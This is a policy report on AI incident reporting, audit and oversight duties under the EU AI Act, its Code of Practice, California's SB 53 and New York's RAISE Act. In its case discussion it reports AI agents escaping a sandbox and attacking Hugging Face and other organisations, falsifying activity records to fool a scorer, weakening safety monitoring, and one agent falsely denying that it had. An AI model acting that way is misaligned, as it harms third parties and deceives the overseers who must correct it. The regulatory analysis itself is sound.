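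Internal audit also depends heavily on the auditors' skill. Auditors who do not understand how models behave may approve neat paperwork and miss a useless test. This is probably the strongest objection for questions at the edge of research, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, because even the developers' own scientists disagree about the answers. Yet many of the failures of 2025 and 2026 were much more ordinary. A classifier was off, a test computer was wrongly connected to the internet, and a warning did not reach the people in charge. A competent auditor with some technical help could have found all of these without settling any scientific question.

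Nobody has shown that internal audit would make AI safer, and banks with large audit departments have still failed. Schuett argues that developers should set up internal audit as an obvious first step, though it may not be sufficient.

Critics of voluntary audit may still expect little from the accord. A developer with something to hide can choose an undemanding auditor, limit the questions or keep the report private. Competition may make this worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careful auditors need protection from others who undercut them. If customers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, developers have little reason to pay for the better one. The companies will also develop the shared standards, so they could choose tests they already pass.

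Voluntary audits can prepare for legislation, because developers and their auditors can find out which checks are practical and a legislature can later require the ones that work. The companies also know their systems better than a new regulator would, so their standards may be more detailed than anything the government could write by January. These are good reasons to start now, but weaker reasons to leave the promises voluntary, since the least careful developer has the most to gain from a lenient audit.

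Outsiders can use the dates to apply modest pressure in the meantime. In January they can ask each company who its auditor is, who chose the firm, what the auditor may examine and whether the board committee will receive the full report. A company can answer these questions without revealing secrets about its models. If it refuses, customers and investors have no good reason to treat the audit as evidence of safety.

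## The EU AI Act's monitoring and incident duties

Developers face no penalty for breaking the White House accord, but those that offer models in Europe can face large fines for breaching their duties under the EU AI Act. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has two sets of rules on monitoring and incidents. One covers the most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The other covers AI products for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or running a power grid, and most of it will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

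### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The rules for models apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model normally falls into this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Article 55 requires the provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to test the model, reduce its systemic risks and keep it secure. The provider must also track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

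The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines in days and the required contents of a report are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

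By April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitments on monitoring and incidents.

### Who is responsible inside the company

In Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The Code includes a model arrangement, and a company that adopts it normally counts as having met this part of the commitment:

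| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking how they manage the risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
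| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assurance where appropriate |

This is very close to the Three Lines Model. Unlike the White House accord, it also specifies that the people who provide assurance report to the board or another independent body instead of to the executives whose work they check. But the Code allows other arrangements that suit a company's structure, so a signatory does not strictly have to set up an internal audit department.

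The third row may be the hardest for existing developers to satisfy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, so he probably could not fill this role in the model arrangement, though Anthropic could give it to someone else. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for its EU duties, and it has a board committee that fits the oversight role well. Signatories also promise to give the people in all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

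The Code does not give any of these people personal power to stop a model. The company promises to proceed with development or release only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, it must respond, for example by restricting use, strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The company makes this judgement itself, but it must explain its criteria in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

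### Monitoring a model after release

Post-market monitoring means systematically collecting and analysing evidence about how an AI performs after release. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a company uses this evidence to check whether its earlier judgement of a model's risks still holds and whether it needs to update its Model Report, the risk assessment it sends to the AI Office.

The Code suggests that a company gather monitoring information by collecting feedback from users, paying people who find faults, watching social media and software repositories for signs of misuse, and keeping logs in ways that protect users' privacy. A company that also runs products built on its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor those too.

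Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is already available to evaluators. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow basic rules, such as handling sensitive data responsibly. It must normally let them publish within 30 business days, but it can ask for longer if early publication would significantly increase systemic risk. These terms are better than those METR accepted for its inquiry at OpenAI, which let OpenAI remove any non-public information. But the Code's terms apply to tests of a released model, and a company could still impose stricter ones on someone investigating an incident inside its offices.

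A signatory must reconsider its framework early if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its procedures are inadequate. It must report a near miss to the AI Office only if a related serious incident follows.

### What a model provider reports, and when

In Commitment 9, signatories promise to look for serious incidents as well as respond to those they notice. They should check sources such as news coverage, police reports and incident databases, and make it easy for customers and others to report problems.

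Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has between two and 15 days to send an initial report, except in exceptional circumstances. The limits, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out, depend on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
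| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the process. The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company does not yet know something, it can say so.

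Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report that adds a root-cause analysis, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as earlier near misses. The company can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep the documentation for at least five years after writing it or after the incident, whichever is later.

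The root cause analysis depends on records that a company has to create before an incident. As act legal points out, the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time anyone discovers the incident. A reporting deadline cannot fill gaps in those records, such as the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts.

The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because they run from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to them until 20 July. If the Code applied, the initial report was due by 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, unless the AI Office can show that the company failed to look for incidents properly.

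The Code is broader than the Act in one respect, because its five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Such a breach is not one of the Act's four harms, although it may cause one, for instance by exposing personal data that EU law protects. A company might therefore have promised to report a breach that the Act alone did not require it to report.

The Commission has published a template for these reports and stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice. If the AI Office used early reports mainly to build cases against the companies that filed them, other companies would have a strong reason to decide that their own incidents were not serious.

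### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has done

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.

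Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, which include GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

These powers make the Commission an exception to the general rule that outsiders cannot stop anything at an AI company. But its power is strongest over access to the European market. If the Commission ordered a recall, a developer in California would have to stop offering the model in Europe, though it could still use the model in its own research.

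The AI Office began using its new powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, and asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models.

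On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

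In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had asked for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to attacks on outside organisations by OpenAI and Anthropic agents. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

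The Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall by early December. This cautious start is consistent with the AI Office's stated approach, described in The EU AI Act Newsletter, of talking to companies first and using formal powers where that fails. The Office's limited resources are another reason for caution. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but it is so small that it will depend heavily on the companies' own analysis to cover every large developer.

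Two cases at OpenAI show that the reporting duty is still uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubted that the Act required the company to file its report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argued that the attack was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

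OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have reported one incident unnecessarily and failed to report another that it should have. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its view of both cases, with confidential details removed.

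### Duties for high-risk systems

The other set of rules covers finished products, which the Act calls AI systems. A system is high-risk if people use it in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, credit, education, policing or critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. If a retailer ranks job applicants with a tool it bought from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

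Under Article 14, the software firm must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore or reverse a ranking, and halt the tool in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the articles cover both technical and institutional control, since a recruiter who sees a problem needs the authority to stop the tool without first seeking managers' permission, as well as the technical means to do so.

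Both companies then have to monitor the tool. Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, to check that it still complies with the Act. Much of the evidence will come from customers like the retailer, which must monitor the tool according to its instructions for use and pass on relevant information. The retailer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for a hiring tool, because a pattern of discrimination may only become visible after a year or more of decisions.

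If the retailer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell both the software firm and the national authority. It does not need the firm's agreement, so this duty gives the customer authority to intervene, although suspending the tool may be expensive for a retailer that has dismissed most of its recruiters.

The software firm has stronger duties because it can change the product for everyone. If it has reason to think the tool breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate. It must also inform the companies that distribute the tool and, where applicable, those that use it. If the tool also presents a risk, the firm must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

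Serious incidents have their own rules, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* has the full text. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates are:

- **15 days** in most cases;
- **10 days** if somebody has died;
- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries.

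The deadlines resemble the Code's, but Article 73 has no five-day category for cyberattacks, and its deadlines can start at a different point. They run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the retailer waited a week before calling the software firm, the firm might have only eight days left to report. Providers therefore have good reason to set a short incident-reporting deadline in their contracts.

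The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must investigate without delay, but until it has notified the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule can conflict with the duty to fix the system immediately. A sensible way to meet both requirements is to notify the authorities at once, preserve an exact copy of the faulty version, and then repair or disable the version in use. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately inform the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

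Other EU laws already require providers of some products, including medical devices, to report accidents. For these products, the AI Act generally adds only the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI tool for reading scans contributed to a patient's death, the manufacturer would report the death under the medical device rules instead of Article 73.

### What is in force now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore delayed many of these rules. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

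| Duty | Start for sensitive uses | Start for safety parts of regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, corrective action and deployers' duties (Articles 14, 20 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Providers' monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally 2 August 2026, but with little or no effect before 2 December 2027 | Formally 2 August 2026, but with little or no effect before 2 August 2028 |

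The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 14, 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they kept their original date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* finds that the change brought forward the monitoring and reporting duties for AI in regulated products. The original Act postponed the classification of those products and all the corresponding duties to August 2027. The new wording postpones only the relevant parts of Chapter III, so the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 apply from the Act's general starting date.

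Providers have formally had to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents since August, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been delayed. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to these systems. The high-risk rules will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, so providers of tools already on sale can argue that Articles 72 and 73 do not yet bind them.

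Other parts of the regulation support this reading. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. That is shortly before December 2027, but would be more than a year late for a duty that began in August 2026. For machinery, they asked for new safety rules that reflect Articles 72 and 73, starting on 2 August 2028, the same date as for other regulated products.

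The best reading is that Articles 72 and 73 are in force but currently apply to almost nothing. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question definitively. A provider whose product had seriously injured people would still be unwise to rely on this reading to avoid reporting, especially as other laws may require a report.

The exemption could matter long after 2027. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Systems that change often will lose the exemption sooner. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

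The regulation also dropped the original Act's requirement that the Commission adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template. Providers still have to write a plan, but they can adapt it more easily to their own products. This makes sense when the same article covers exam software and lift controls, though authorities will find it harder to compare companies' plans.

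The guidance on Article 73 does not appear to be final either. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). An undated list from IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange information, shows the guidance as still in preparation.

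The draft still indicates how the Commission interprets the law. Its examples of a malfunction include wrong classifications, significant drops in accuracy and periods when a system does not work (Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*). A malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms. For breaches of fundamental rights, the draft gives examples from recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification (A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025)). Providers probably need the most help with these cases, because a discriminatory ranking is harder to notice than a death and may look like an ordinary business decision.

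### When an incident needs one report or two

A frontier model and a product built on it can have different providers, and each provider has its own duty to report. The table covers the case where the model's provider has signed the Code and the high-risk rules apply in full.

| Example | Report on the model? | Report on the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal the weights of a released frontier model | Yes, to the AI Office within 5 days | No, because no high-risk system has malfunctioned |
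| A hiring tool built on a small, specialised model rejects women because of a fault | No, because the model does not pose systemic risk | Yes, to the national authority within 15 days |
| A system that runs a power grid misreads sensor data because of a fault in the frontier model it uses, and causes serious and irreversible disruption | Yes, to the AI Office within 2 days | Yes, to the national authority within 2 days |

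In the third example, the two reports may arrive at different times. The grid operator will probably notice the disruption immediately, so the system's provider may have to report before anyone knows that the underlying model was at fault. The model developer's two-day deadline starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The provider's report can therefore help the AI Office ask the developer the right questions, if the national authority passes it on quickly.

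If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises both. A developer that sold a hiring tool based on its own frontier model would send both reports to the AI Office, which would pass the information about the system to the national authority. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and certain systems from banks and the police.

The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office stronger investigative powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to preserve records, and it can inspect premises in the EU, copy documents and question staff. It can make a company's promises binding and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income until the company complies. Preservation orders could be especially valuable after an incident, because companies may delete routine logs within months. Inspections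 will probably be less useful for companies whose engineers and computers are in California.

### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act was written mainly for models that reach customers. Article 2 applies the rules for general-purpose models to companies that place them on the EU market, and excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (reproduced with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escaped from tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

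There are good arguments that the Act's duties also apply to unreleased models. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its use. Under the Act's explanatory introduction, some models that companies use purely for internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model, before and after release. An unreleased version could therefore legally be part of a model that customers already use.

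Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss the whole incident as research on an unreleased model. The research model that most of the agents used is harder to classify. If it came from the same initial training run as one of OpenAI's products, its behaviour would arguably fall under Article 55 too. If it came from a separate run, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover it at all.

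A future attack in which every agent ran on a separate, unreleased model might therefore fall outside the reporting duty, even if it did the same damage. The Commission could narrow this gap by explaining when it considers an internal model part of a marketed one, but only new legislation could clearly cover models with no connection to the market.

Under the high-risk rules, a company that builds a system for its own use in the EU is putting it into service, so it becomes both provider and deployer. From December 2027, an AI developer in Dublin that introduced its own tool to rank job applicants would have to monitor the tool, keep its logs and report serious incidents, even if it never sold the tool. The company's coding agents might be able to change its security settings or start a training run, but they would not normally count as high-risk, because AI research is not on the Act's list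 of sensitive uses.

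## California's and New York's incident reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to tell the state about dangers from models that only their own staff use. The EU AI Act is unclear on this subject. But SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that, according to a state official, OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind.

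### Whom SB 53 covers and what they publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

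All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model they release. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, send summaries of internal risks to the state and run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue would therefore have to report critical safety incidents but not publish a framework for preventing them.

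The computing threshold is easy to apply, but it could miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

A safety framework must cover ten subjects. Several concern what happens inside the company:

- how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally;
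- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer decides what to promise on each subject. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A company does not have to create a review board or name anyone with intervention authority, but it must follow whatever framework it publishes, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

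An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo yearly outside audits, according to Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, left both requirements out of SB 53.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In the framework's short chapter on responsibility, OpenAI names the subsidiary that answers for compliance, mentions legal and compliance reviews, and refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. It is unclear whether breaking a rule in that appendix would also break the law.

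OpenAI applies the framework to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight. SB 53 mentions circumvention as only one example of an internal risk, so OpenAI may be reading its duty too narrowly.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

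A critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

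Only the fourth event can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Theft of a model's weights is not reportable by itself, even though the thieves could use the model for years. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft within five days.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

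The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can choose to add to it later. The office could therefore learn that a model had deceived its developer without learning why the monitoring failed.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this was because the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

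The first reason is strong, but the second is doubtful because the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was instead designed to find out whether models could hack.

Snow also spoke 16 days before METR reported that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity. This evidence makes the fourth category harder to dismiss, but it does not settle the matter. The agents seemed mostly to be trying to fool an automatic scorer, and someone would still have to show that their behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

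The two cases OpenAI disclosed in October look closer to that category. Agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report for every security problem at an AI company. That is sensible, since reports of ordinary faults would bury the serious cases. But an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company is not an ordinary fault, and a state that wants early warning of catastrophes should want to know about it.

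### Quarterly summaries of internal risks

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the duty to publish a report with each new model would not have applied to it. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The summaries also cover models that the company keeps internal.

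The duty has some weaknesses. The state receives only a summary of the assessment, and the law sets no minimum content. A company that has done no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it would be in breach if its framework had promised one. Quarterly summaries also can't be relied on to give timely warning. OpenAI's agents went from their first improvised message board to the attack in less than two months, so the next summary might have arrived too late.

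A separate rule makes the summaries more trustworthy by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, relied on biological classifiers that were switched off for its contractors. To be excused for the same mistake in a summary, a company would have to show both that it acted in good faith and that relying on the classifiers without checking them was reasonable.

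The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need the information, and the public cannot request them. This secrecy lets a company describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from telling whether the summaries are candid or whether officials with the right expertise read them.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

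Employees can tell the state what a company's summary leaves out. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

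The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. A good-faith belief is enough for these reports, which makes this route easier for someone who has seen a worrying sign but cannot judge its importance. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The board therefore has a source of information that doesn't depend on managers deciding what to pass on.

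The protection has a serious gap because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or other breach of the law, but a dangerous experiment may be legal.

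SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. However serious the danger discussed, its protections would therefore not by themselves cover the conversations with METR that Tomek Korbak says were at issue in his dismissal from OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties on developers but was not specific enough. She signed the amendments, which bring the act closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

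| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
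| Who can update the details | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | The new office, by making rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces the law | The attorney general | The attorney general and, for some duties, the new office |

Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, single out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. If the attack had qualified under both laws, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York and on 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its involvement publicly on 21 July, before either deadline, so neither would have made much difference, though they matter more for a company that wants to keep an incident quiet.

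New York's power to make rules may prove more useful than its shorter deadline. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The new office could make rules within the act's limits to clarify difficult cases, such as attacks during tests, without waiting for another bill. According to Davis Polk, it may also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. That would spare companies some duplicate work.

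The penalties are small for these companies (New York's are taken from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold, while EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. New York's act also gives private citizens no right to sue. The laws will therefore probably influence large developers more through publicity and the risk of making a false statement to a regulator than through fines.

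### SB 53's first year

Developers have published safety frameworks and reports on new models under the public part of SB 53. The confidential part is much harder to judge. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If the law's definition of an incident excludes nearly everything that happens, those figures could be close to zero without being good evidence of safety.

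SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local found that the law also did not cover unauthorised access to other organisations' systems by agents at Anthropic and Meta, or a case in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, and that its design allowed for updates as threats changed.

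The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group claims that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The accusation concerns one of the law's clearer duties. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including the results. In its framework, OpenAI lists loss of control as one of four risk categories and promises to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control levels "exploratory", which might excuse an uncertain result but would be a poor reason for publishing no assessment.

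OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By December, California lawmakers also wanted to review the law (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*).

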